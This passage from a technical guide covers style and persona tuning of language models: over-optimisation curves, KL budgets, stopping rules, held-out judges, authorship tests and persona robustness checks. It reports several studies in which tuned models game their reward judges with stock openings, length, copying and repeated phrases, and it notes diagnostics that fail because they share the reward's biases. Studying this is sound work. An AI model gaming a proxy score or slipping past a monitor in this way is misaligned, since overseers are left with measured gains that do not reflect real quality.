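As β falls from 0.5 to 0.2, nearly all of the added score comes from a real change in style. Between 0.2 and 0.1 the score rises by another third of a point, but more than four fifths of that comes from the tic, because almost every reply is already dry. A team that watched only the total score would mistake this for continued progress.

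Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and tics are rarely independent of everything else, but the formula is still a quick way to check a known bias. To keep this tic below 10% of replies, the team needs a β of at least 0.3. The required β rises in proportion to the bonus, which the one-feature edits in the pre-training tests measure.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues produced the standard measurements of how quality changes with optimisation. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people as the "gold" judge. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its ratings, then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. As the GPT-3 models moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

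They measured the distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection no estimate is necessary, because

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 0.19 nats for the better of two replies, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. (If replies can tie, the formula is an upper limit.) The gold score G then followed two simple curves:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad G_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

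The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues connect a with the noise discount and b with extremal failure. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave higher peaks. The best-of-n curve, fitted on values of n up to 1,000, successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The curves are flat near the top, which matters for deciding when to stop. At half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the peak's KL, the best-of-n curve has reached 75% of its maximum gain and the reinforcement-learning curve about 85%.

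Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A larger penalty made the policy stop at a shorter distance, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without a penalty. The penalty worked like early stopping, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

The models in these experiments are now old, but the pattern has turned up repeatedly since. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for it in DPO and two related methods that also need no separate judge. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. All three methods gave curves that rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted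 them well. With a weak penalty, the best model often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. So a team that uses DPO also has to decide how hard to tune, but has no visible score to watch.

One result from Rafailov and colleagues suggests that light tuning isn't necessarily safe. Length explained more of what the models had learned under tight KL budgets than under loose ones, and more in smaller models than in larger ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features first. Stopping early limits the total change, but a high proportion of that change may be tics.

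*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows this rise and fall with judges that grade against written rubrics. In a medical run, the gold score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training proxy kept rising to 72%.

Creative writing is the closest of these settings to style work. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tuned Qwen3 models to write stories, using small judge models for training and a 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, as the gold standard. They tried five values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty in DPO. The weakest penalty, 0.002, gave the highest peak gold rating, 1122 on an Elo scale, compared with 357 for the strongest, 0.1. The weakly penalised model also drifted further. A team that cautiously set a strict KL limit would have given up most of the measured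 gain.

But in one of their main configurations, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint that the gold judge rated highest began with the same line. The rating is therefore not enough to tell whether the writing had improved. The result also shows that a model can be at the peak of an over-optimisation curve and already have an obvious tic, if the gold judge doesn't penalise it either.

The effect of model size also varies between experiments. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. In the DPO experiments, the smallest model deteriorated soonest. Raychev and colleagues found the reverse when their judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, and the two smallest peaked near the end, at about step 460. A stopping point found in a pilot on a small model may not suit a larger one.

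### Newer accounts of how far to go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data behind the judge. In their account the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from.

The gain in score grows with the square root of the KL divergence K. If scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the exponential tilt raises the average by σ²/β and uses σ²/(2β²) nats of KL, so the gain is σ√(2K). Two nats therefore raise the score by two standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes four times the KL. With the noise discount at r = 0.6, the same two nats raise style by 1.2 standard deviations.

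The log M term limits how long this can continue. Once K passes the logarithm of the effective amount of data, the judge provides no more information, and further optimisation mostly fits the judge's mistakes. The budget should therefore grow very slowly with the data, by about 2.3 nats for ten times as many comparisons. The rule is better for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one, because the effective amount of data also depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, which nobody knows in advance.

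Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gains depend on data, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and judges of up to 4 billion parameters. Their formula fitted the gains very well, though for the smallest judge a plain logarithm did about as well (99.2% of the variance explained against 99.0%). They selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the formula is still untested for the kind of tuning most style teams do.

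Wahi compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its replies and rewriting its prompt, and argues that none of the three is safest in general. Restricting the method protects the model only when the method can't concentrate on the outputs that the score overrates. In his example with five possible outputs, the average true quality starts at 0.31. If the score overrates two rare, poor outputs, both flexible tuning and best-of-n first more than double the true quality and then lose much or all of the gain. A limited set of prompts can't concentrate on those rare outputs, and true quality ends at 0.60. But if the score overrates the most common output, the same prompts reduce true quality to 0.04.

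For best-of-n and similar methods, Khalaf and colleagues proved under fairly general conditions that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. With a flawed score, quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. If it falls from the start, it is better not to tune toward that score at all.

### Checkpoints, plots and a stopping rule

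Developers should save the model's weights every time they evaluate it. Raychev and colleagues evaluated every 10 steps, but their training script saved weights only every 50, so the best model they measured might not have been saved. Evenly spaced checkpoints are reasonable for reinforcement learning, since Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, the square root of KL, grows steadily. A few extra checkpoints in the first tenth of the run are worth the disk space, because performance can drop early. Sahoo and Shenk's model fell from 42 correct answers out of 84 at step 15 to 28 at step 45 of a 476-step run.

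The most useful plot shows the training score and a held-out score on the same axes, against d or the number of steps, with each gain divided by that score's standard deviation among untuned replies. By the noise discount, if the two scores correlate at 0.6 on untuned replies, the held-out gain should be about 0.6 times the training gain. A held-out line clearly below that prediction indicates something worse than noise, often well before the line turns down. The comparison fails if both scores share a weakness. For example, Sahoo and Shenk's separate warning score depended almost entirely on length, and it rose with the training score as the answers disappeared.

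A second plot should track the surface features that moved the score in the tests before training, and the most common opening lines and phrases. In the invented example above, the tic rose from 5% to 20% of replies while most of the score gain was still real, so counting how often it appeared would have revealed the problem earlier than the held-out score did.

Training statistics are a poor guide to when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between DPO's loss and the quality of the resulting summaries. Waiting for the training score to level off is also unreliable because, as Wahi notes, true quality may start to fall before the score stops rising. The Oxford group stopped where the warmth score flattened, which was adequate for supervised fine-tuning but would be riskier in reinforcement learning.

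A sensible rule is to stop when the held-out score has stayed below its best value by more than its margin of error for three evaluations in a row. The team writes this rule down before the run, and afterward keeps the earliest checkpoint whose held-out score is within the margin of error of the best. Because the curves are flat near the top, this usually sacrifices little quality and avoids a lot of drift. The chosen checkpoint needs fresh measurements, because picking the highest of many noisy values is a small case of regressional Goodhart. *Autorubric* (2026) acknowledges this about its own results. The best of its ten checkpoints came at step 25, with a validation score of 0.795, and the score had dropped to 0.629 by step 45.

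Choosing how hard to tune takes less work with best-of-n. Developers can generate one large pool of replies per prompt, work out which reply would be selected at each value of n, and find the n at which the held-out score peaks. Khalaf and colleagues automate this search. They also apply it to a softer version of best-of-n, in which a higher score makes a reply more likely to be selected but doesn't guarantee it.

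KL is still worth recording, because a sudden jump often means training has become unstable. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it this way, stopping a run when KL rises too quickly for several steps or the training score falls sharply. Neither condition would detect a model steadily learning a tic. In the *Autorubric* run, KL stayed within bounds while the validation score collapsed.

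The reason is that KL doesn't measure the direction of a change. In the table, dryness and the tic account for almost the same KL at β = 0.1. Wahi gives a simpler case with three equally likely outputs, one of which the score overrates. Moving probability away from that output can reduce the error at a KL of 0.28 nats, while moving a little toward it increases the error at a KL of 0.013 nats. He also derives an upper limit on how much a given KL can add to the average error, but at 2 nats the limit equals the error's whole range, so it rules nothing out.

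A KL figure can also look negligible because of its units. At step 45, Sahoo and Shenk's log showed a KL of 0.007. Training software often reports KL per token, and if their figure is per token, it amounts to about one nat over a 150-token reply. By the same arithmetic, the tic that spread to 75% of replies would register as only 0.008 nats per token in 300-token replies.

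## Testing the result with judges, prompts and readers kept out of training

After choosing a checkpoint, developers need to measure it again with judges, prompts or readers that had no part in producing it. A team that tests its model on new prompts but keeps the same judge has held out only the prompts. If the model has learned to produce what that judge scores highly, it will do the same for the new prompts, and the test will show a gain whether or not the model has really improved.

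### What to hold out

New prompts are the weakest of the three tests. They show whether the model has memorised particular replies, which is seldom the problem in style tuning. A stock opening learned on 2,000 prompts will also appear on the next 200.

New topics are a little stronger, because they can show that a style depends on its subject. A model tuned on witty replies about travel may only have learned jokes about airports. When the target is a particular writer, developers can also keep some of the writer's works away from both the model and the judge, then compare the model's output with those works. The model then gets less credit for reusing names, settings and phrases from texts it has studied. New formats go further still. A model tuned on short stories should keep the style in a letter, a set of instructions or a long conversation. (Persona classifiers need a test on new formats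 too, as part of the persona check.)

None of these changes affects the judge's own faults, so a new judge is usually more useful than all of them. It should come from a different model family than the training judge and be trained on different data. Rewording the same model's rubric hardly makes it a new judge, and two classifiers trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. The strongest test uses human readers who don't know which model wrote each text.

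### A model tuned to write like Jane Austen

*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, December 2025) shows how much can depend on one judge. The researchers tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the style of a classic novelist. They made four versions, one each for *Pride and Prejudice*, *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* and *A Tale of Two Cities*.

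Their judge is an authorship-similarity embedding. They started with a model built to search text by meaning and retrained it on 100,000 pairs of passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of old books. The target similarity was 1 for passages from different books by the same author and 0 for passages by different authors. Both passages in a pair came from the same subject category, such as adventure stories, to make topic less useful for telling authors apart. To get targets between 0 and 1, they had another model rewrite part of each passage and set the target according to how much it rewrote. The retraining worked well on human prose. Average similarity fell only from 0.72 to 0.68 for same-author pairs, but from 0.66 to 0.27 for different-author pairs.

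The group then tuned the story models by reinforcement learning. The reward was a weighted sum of three scores: style (0.6), content (0.3) and completeness (0.1). The style score was the judge's measure of similarity between the story and a passage from the target book. A small language model scored the content on whether the story followed the plot and was cleanly written. The completeness score rewarded stories that had the right length and ended with "THE END". For the final results, the group put the judge's similarity score on a scale from 0 to 1.

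| Target author | Tuned 8B model | Best of four larger models not tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
| Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |

The best untuned score, 0.663, came from GPT-oss-120B, a model about fifteen times larger, and rose only to 0.731 when the prompt included samples of Twain. The table can't show whether the tuned model's lead comes from skill at imitating Austen or from training to score well on this particular embedding, because the same judge was used at every stage and the larger models had never been tuned toward it. Before the reinforcement learning, the group trained the base model on stories that GPT-oss-120B wrote in imitation of the four books, and used the judge to filter those stories. The judge then supplied the largest part of the reward. The group chose the strength of the KL penalty by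 comparing reward curves, which depended on the judge's scores, and then used the same judge to grade the results.

Liu and colleagues left *Pride and Prejudice* and *Tess* out of the judge's training data, and describe the scores for those two books as evidence that the judge generalises to unseen titles. The two unseen titles scored 0.984 and 0.819 and the other two 0.962 and 0.807, so familiarity with a book doesn't seem to have inflated its score. Leaving books out of the judge's training data doesn't address the larger risk that the story models learned the judge's weaknesses. Those models were trained throughout reinforcement learning to raise this judge's score, with passages from those same books as the reference.

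Measured against the levels of holding out, the experiment looks like this:

| Level | Held out? |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, 200 for each author |
| Topics | Partly. The ten test plots were new to the reinforcement-learning stage, but the earlier supervised stage had used them |
| Target texts | Two of the four books for the judge, none for the story models |
| Output format | No. Every test asked for a story of the same length, with a prompt of the same form |
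| Judge | No |
| Judge's family and training data | No |
| Human readers | None |

The group also gives no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so the published figures don't show whether some of the gain came from the supervised stage. If it did, over-optimisation would be a smaller worry.

### The ceiling check

A score can also be too good. To put raw similarity s on the 0-to-1 scale, Liu and colleagues used two quartiles from pairs of genuine passages:

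$$\text{score} = \frac{s - Q_{25}(\text{different authors})}{Q_{75}(\text{same author}) - Q_{25}(\text{different authors})}$$

Scores below 0 are set to 0, and scores above 1 are set to 1. A score of 1.0 therefore means that a story resembles the reference passage at least as closely as the 75th percentile of genuine same-author pairs, a level that only a quarter of those pairs reach.

For passages of 1,500 words, the lower quartile is 0.226 and the upper quartile is 0.816. Genuine same-author pairs have an average raw similarity of 0.663, or about 0.74 on the scale. The conversion is approximate because the group doesn't say which passage length set the scale, and the averages in two of its tables differ somewhat. All four tuned models averaged more than 0.74, and the Austen model's stories averaged 0.016 below the maximum. This judge scores those stories as closer to *Pride and Prejudice*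 than most pairs of books by the same author are to each other.

Taken literally, that is implausible, but it has innocent explanations. The genuine pairs came from two different books, while each story model targeted a single book, and two passages from one novel would probably score higher than passages from two. The scale also pools hundreds of authors, and Austen may be more uniform than most of them. The group suggests that Dickens and Hardy scored lower because they mix in French, dialect and archaic words. A pastiche can also be more typical of an author than the author's own pages, because a real novelist writes plain linking passages, while an imitator may produce the most recognisable kind of sentence every time. Some developers would be happy with that, although it isn't quite the same as writing like Austen.

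The more worrying explanation is that the stories share vocabulary or subject matter with the references. The group concedes that the judge may still respond to this overlap, because it began as a model for searching by meaning.

To distinguish between these explanations, the developers could score real passages with the same judge and references, including some from elsewhere in *Pride and Prejudice*, some from *Emma* and some from Austen's contemporaries. If other passages from the same novel also average 0.98, the model's score is unremarkable. If they average 0.85, the model's score reflects something that Austen's own prose lacks. The same check works for any style with good examples to score. When a tuned assistant scores higher than the warmest replies that people could find or write, developers should read the assistant's replies before concluding that it has improved.

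### Authorship verification as an outside test

Forensic linguists have methods for deciding whether one person wrote two texts, a task they call authorship verification. These methods are a useful outside test of author imitation because their developers built them to catch impostors and no story model has trained against them. Some are more independent than others of the Birmingham judge, which learned from the same kind of task. A method that masks the content words and counts grammatical patterns has less in common with the judge than another embedding would.

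Zeng and Nini tested six authorship verification methods on imitations by GPT-4o in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (March 2026). The model received samples of a person's emails, text messages or tweets and rewrote someone else's text to match. Nearly all the results were evidence against the target author having written the imitation, and elaborate prompts did no better than a one-sentence instruction.

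In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by one person and asked for a review of something else in the same style. They repeated this for 100 reviewers with unusually consistent styles, and used an authorship embedding to measure the distance between each imitation and the real reviews. An imitation passed if this distance fell below a cut-off that separates same-author pairs from different-author pairs. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%, and none of the other four passed more than 1.5%.

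Gemini succeeded mostly by copying. Its reviews contained 690 to 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly, depending on the prompt, while the reviewers' own texts shared only 58 sentences with one another. One of the two prompts forbade copying, which greatly reduced it in GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast but made little difference to Gemini. So even an outside test needs a check for overlap. Developers can count the sentences and long phrases in the tuned model's output that also appear in the target texts, and compare that count with how often the author reuses their own wording.

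Both studies show that a good imitation is hard to achieve when the examiner is new. But they used prompting, which is weaker than tuning, so they don't show that the Austen model would fail. The Birmingham group's untuned models also scored poorly, and it is still unknown how the tuned ones would do under another examiner.

A tuned model could move much closer to Austen and still fail a verification test because it also sounds like a language model. Zeng and Nini found that some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by the wrong human. On emails, one embedding's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for the imitations than for human impostors, probably because the method partly detects machine-written text.

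Developers can avoid this problem by comparing machine-written texts with each other. With four models, each tuned to a different author, they can score every model against every author, for sixteen scores in total. The Austen model should be closer to Austen than the Hardy, Dickens and Twain models are, and the same should hold for each of the others. A machine accent shared by all four models largely cancels out in this comparison. If the Austen model is the closest to all four authors, it has probably learned a general nineteenth-century style.

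### Judges that took no part in training

For styles that belong to no particular author, the nearest equivalent is a judge built differently from the one used in training. In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rewrite a few sentences in an unfamiliar writer's style from a handful of samples, using one style embedding to steer the rewriting and another to grade it. They also gave competing systems the steering embedding instead of the grading one, so that no system could optimize directly for the measure.

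The system can also rerank its rewrites, selecting the best of five candidates. On Reddit posts, this made the rewrites more faithful to the original meaning but barely changed their style. The overall score, which combines movement toward the target style with preservation of meaning, rose from 0.418 to 0.485 because meaning preservation rose from 0.578 to 0.791. Movement toward the target author, measured in the held-out embedding, slipped from 0.152 to 0.147. The reranker takes its style target from the first embedding, so the held-out one had no influence on the selection.

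In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to produce the next line of an everyday conversation. The judge, another copy of the same model, compared each line with what the person had really said, for similar meaning and completeness. Its scores rose throughout training, but the replies grew long and effusive, repeated earlier turns word for word, and sometimes offered several possible answers in parentheses. Two people then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. They picked the untuned model's reply 36.5% of the time and never picked one from the models tuned on the judge.

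Gandhi and colleagues report that all these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that they had kept out of training because of its cost. They give no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the failure Claude's scores would have revealed. The small judge had looked acceptable before training, when its scores on 100 samples correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5 for both criteria. Such agreement is weak evidence that the two judges will also agree on the tuned model's replies, so developers need to run the held-out judge again on those replies.

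One held-out judge can also overstate an improvement. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write fiction and had three judges from other companies compare its writing with the untuned model's. With their baseline method, which used a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to the maximum, but the win rate on one of the held-out writing tests did not improve consistently over the run. The table gives win rates on another test, where 50% would mean no change.

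| Judge | Fixed rubric | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.1% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.9% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.7% | 59.2% |

A team that used only GPT-5.2 as a judge would have reported a clear gain for the fixed rubric, while a team that used only Claude would have seen almost none. The new method has the original version of the model compare pairs of stories instead of scoring each one, and adds a criterion to the rubric every 100 steps. All three judges preferred its stories, though by different amounts. When judges disagree this much, it is safer to report every judge's result and rely on the lowest.

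### How large the held-out gain should be

Under the noise discount, the held-out gain should equal the training gain times the correlation between the two scores, with both gains measured in standard deviations. A smaller held-out gain is therefore not a warning sign in itself. In an invented example, a team tunes for dry humour and its judge's average mark rises from 50 to 74. Untuned replies to the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 12, so the gain is 2 standard deviations. For the correlation between the judge and human readers, the team uses 0.35, the value Gandhi and colleagues measured for style with Claude Opus 4.5. (They considered it too low and left style out of their reward.) The readers' ratings should then rise by 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 standard deviations. If those ratings run from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the expected rise is 0.56 points.

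The team now has readers rate tuned and untuned replies to 200 new prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 0.16. A rise of 0.5 points would fit the prediction and mean that the judge is noisy but the model has become drier. A rise of 0.1 would be far too small, and most of the judge's 24 points would have to come from something that readers don't perceive as dryness. A rise of 0.9 would also need explaining. Readers may be giving the tuned replies credit for being generally better.

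This comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation. The 0.35 comes from only 50 samples, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.57. The expected rise could then be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.92 points, and almost no result would contradict it. With 400 rated replies, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.69 points, and a rise of 0.1 would fall well below it. The ratings must also be of the same kind throughout, because the average of three readers' ratings is less noisy than a single rating and correlates better with the judge.

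### Judges that share a bias

Even a held-out gain of exactly the predicted size can be partly false. Suppose that two judges' scores are

$$S_1 = T + B + N_1, \qquad S_2 = T + B + N_2$$

where T is the target style, B is a bias that both judges share, such as a liking for long replies, and N₁ and N₂ are each judge's own noise. Let all of these vary independently and by the same amount. The two scores then correlate at 2/3. If tuning raises S₁ by 3 points, the noise discount implies that 1 point is style, 1 is the shared bias and 1 is noise. The held-out score S₂ rises by 2 points, exactly as a correlation of 2/3 predicts, yet half of that rise is bias.

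Averaging ten judges of the same kind removes nearly all the noise but leaves all of B. Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either, as the widespread preference for markdown in Soumik's tests showed. A panel is more useful the more its members' mistakes differ. Developers can check this by giving every judge the one-feature edits from the tests before training. If all the judges give higher scores for an added bulleted list, their agreement that a model has improved is weak evidence when that model has started using lists.

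In Sahoo and Shenk's legal-reasoning experiment, a separate warning score used the same three components as the reward, with different weights. It rose from 0.836 to 0.982 while accuracy collapsed. Anyone using it as a held-out measure of lawyerly writing would have concluded that the writing had improved. By the end, nearly every reply scored close to 0.99, so the score no longer distinguished between them. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the reward it monitors.

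They also checked whether each case citation had a believable form. All twelve case names that their program extracted from the tuned model's held-out replies passed. This check had little in common with the reward, but it was too weak, since a made-up case name can look normal. A held-out measure has to be independent of the training score and good at detecting the target, and developers should test how well it detects the target on known examples before they trust it. A comparison with the correct answers finally exposed the problem with the legal model. Style work has no correct answers to compare against, so human readers are the closest substitute.

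### Blinded human readers

Human ratings confirmed the gain in the fiction experiment. Motwani and colleagues paid three professional annotators to each compare 500 pairs of stories, one by the tuned model and one by the untuned model, in random order. The annotators preferred the tuned model's story 70.5% of the time, close to the automated judges' result. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, whereas three people choosing at random would agree on 25%. Few reported gains in writing have such strong support, but the annotators were asked which story was better, so the result is evidence of quality more than of any particular style.

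Authorial style is harder to judge. Shin and colleagues had raters pass a short test in telling authors apart, then showed them eight samples by the target author and asked whether that author was more likely to have written the original text or its rewrite. Raters chose *HyperStyler*'s rewrites 61% of the time without reranking and 58% with it.

The evidence doesn't support attributing that drop to Goodhart's law, although the overall automatic score had risen. The difference isn't statistically significant, and with 100 pairs the margin of error on either figure is about 10 points. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The held-out embedding showed no real change in style either. An older system, TinyStyler, also received lower ratings with reranking, 51% against 59%, which might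 justify a larger study. For now, the best reading is that reranking had no detectable effect on style.

About 500 comparisons give a margin of error of 4 or 5 percentage points, while 100 can reveal only large changes. Readers should answer one question about the style ("Which of these is drier?") and a separate one about which reply they prefer, since otherwise a general improvement can be mistaken for a change in style. It also helps to include genuine examples of the target style, because if readers can't tell those from ordinary replies, their judgments of the tuned model are weak evidence. If the readers disagree as much as the *HyperStyler* raters did, the team needs more readers for each pair, or readers who know the style well.

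Blind comparisons can also miss repetition across a model's outputs, and adding more readers won't fix this. Someone who reads only one story by the tuned model can't know that the next forty begin the same way.

### Counting repeated phrases and openings

A short script can find such repetition. It counts how many of a few hundred replies to different prompts begin with the same eight or ten words. It then calculates the share of replies that contain each phrase of three to five words, and sorts the phrases by how much that share has grown since before tuning. A tic like the invented "Ah, the eternal question" would appear at the top of the list. The first count alone would have caught the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' stories.

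Similar signs appear in the other experiments. Motwani and colleagues found more repeated phrases in stories from the model trained on a fixed rubric, and stray non-English words in a few of them. In the legal experiment, five of the twelve case names that passed the citation check were *Boxx v. Long*. Liu and colleagues warn that training on only 50 plots may encourage similar openings in their stories, but they don't publish a count.

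Developers should measure repetition both within each reply and across replies. To measure it within a text, Zeng and Nini cut texts to equal length and calculated three statistics: the compressed file size, the unpredictability of the words, and the number of different words divided by the total. By all three, GPT-4o's imitations were more varied than the real authors' writing. But a model can use a rich vocabulary in every story and still open each one with the same sentence, which only a count across replies would show.

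People repeat themselves too, so some repetition is appropriate. The reviewers in Gupta and Ishihara's study reused whole sentences from one product to the next, and most of the models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did. It is useful to compare a model's repetition with the target author's, or with good human examples of the style when there is no single author. Even a phrase Austen really wrote is a tic if it occurs in one out of a hundred of her passages and in forty out of a hundred generated stories.

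## Checking the persona: self-description, behaviour, pressure and change of format

A held-out judge or a panel of readers can confirm that a model's replies have the intended manner, but not that the model has the intended persona. To check the persona, developers can test in turn whether the model describes itself as intended, whether it acts that way, and whether the character persists through a request to drop it, a different kind of task and a long conversation. The early checks are easy to run, but a model can pass them and still fail the later ones. Developers should also run every check on the untuned model, because ordinary assistants already describe themselves as having many of the traits that developers want.

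### Self-description against behaviour

The easiest check is to ask the model about itself. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested how far the answers can be trusted. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

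The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game that measured risk-taking, the model was told that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them, then decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. To test for sycophancy, Han and colleagues gave the model a moral dilemma with no correct answer, then presented it again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded how often the model switched. Other tasks measured stereotyping, whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it gave the same confidence on a second look. They repeated each measurement 27 times, varying the system prompt, the temperature (how random the sampling is) and the run.

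Research on people predicts which way most of these traits and behaviours should go together. In the models, about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold, so the questionnaire answers probably had some connection with behaviour. But 52% of the significant links went in the human direction, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the answers didn't mean what they would mean from a person. Only the largest Qwen model matched the human directions clearly more often than chance, at 82%.

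Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, using three prompting methods from earlier research. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict from a score whether the persona prompt was present. For self-reported agreeableness the coefficient was 3.95, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 50. Sycophancy, which goes with agreeableness in people, barely predicted the prompt, with a coefficient of 0.03 (p = 0.67). Results varied between the prompting methods and some were significant, but the sycophancy coefficients ranged only from −0.05 to 0.32, and 0.32 multiplies the odds by less than 1.4.

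A persona prompt for self-regulation produced a similar gap. It raised self-reported self-regulation but did not reliably change risk-taking in the card game. The prompt also raised self-reported conscientiousness by more than self-regulation, and lowered agreeableness and openness. A questionnaire is therefore an imprecise check even of self-description.

The experiment tested prompting, not tuning, which may change behaviour more. The sycophancy result also doesn't show that the persona failed, because a company that asks for a kind assistant would be glad if it stayed kind without giving in to the user. The result does show that developers can't infer one behaviour from another by analogy with people, so they have to test behaviour that their own persona implies. For a cautious persona, they could offer the model choices between gambles with stated odds. For a candid one, they could have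 a user proudly present a flawed plan and count how often the model mentions the flaw.

Maiya and colleagues avoid self-reports by having the model choose between traits. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answers an ordinary user's question, and a judge guesses which trait it chose. From 25,000 such replies, they calculated a rating for each trait, much as chess players are rated from their games. The trait rankings of their three models had an average correlation with one another of 0.44 before tuning and 0.87 after all three had character training for the "loving" persona.

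This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it still shows only which manner of replying the model chooses. A model could pick "supportive" every time and still give terrible support. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the teacher that wrote the preferred replies for training, so its judgements may partly reflect its own version of each trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and suggest adding human raters and other judges.

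### Requests to drop the character

If a character is only a role, it should disappear when somebody tells the model to stop acting. Maiya and colleagues tested their three models and eleven personas for this. Each model answered 500 ordinary prompts, then answered them eight more times, each time with a different added instruction. One instruction was to forget any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to the model's real identity. A small classifier, trained on the replies to the unaltered prompts, then predicted which of the eleven personas had produced each new reply.

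One study compared full character training with its first stage alone (preference optimisation on the teacher's replies). It also tested two methods that leave the weights unchanged: a system prompt describing the persona, and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to push its replies toward a trait. Prompted personas were the most fragile and often slipped into the tone of a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Full training did best on average, ahead of the first stage alone.

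In a further test, the untuned model wrote the first reply, the user asked for more, and the tuned model continued the conversation. The earlier reply makes the tuned model more likely to return to its old manner. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of a persona's replies that it identifies with the share of its guesses for that persona that are right. Guessing at random among eleven personas would score about 0.09.

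| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full character training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage, fine-tuning on the model's own transcripts, clearly helps here. The comparison with system prompts is harder to interpret, because a prompted model is told to be sarcastic and later told to stop, so it is arguably following instructions when it stops. The trained model has no such conflict, because its default manner has changed and responding naturally now means responding sarcastically. The result is good evidence that training changed the default, but weaker evidence that the character would hold against a user who plainly wants something else.

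The classifier's task was also easy. It chose among eleven very different personas, with no option for "none of these", so a faint trace of a persona, such as a single rhyme or an extra apology, could be enough to identify it. A high F1 shows that the personas can still be told apart, but a persona could become much weaker without lowering the score.

A stronger persona can also make replies less coherent. When asked about a claim that vaccines exist to make doctors money, the Llama model steered to be "sarcastic" produced a tirade in capitals with dozens of words strung together by hyphens. A persona classifier might well give that reply the top score. GLM 4.5 Air, again the judge, compared replies for coherence and rated full training above steering in 78% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. It rated full training above prompting in about 90% of cases for Llama and Qwen, but only 57%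 for Gemma.

Some requests to drop a persona are reasonable. If a user writes that her father has died and asks for no jokes, the model should make none, but a demand to reveal its "true self" should not make a candid assistant any less candid. Developers should write down the right response to each request before testing and report results for reasonable and unreasonable requests separately, because pooling them gives the best score to a model that ignores everything the user asks.

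### New topics and new formats

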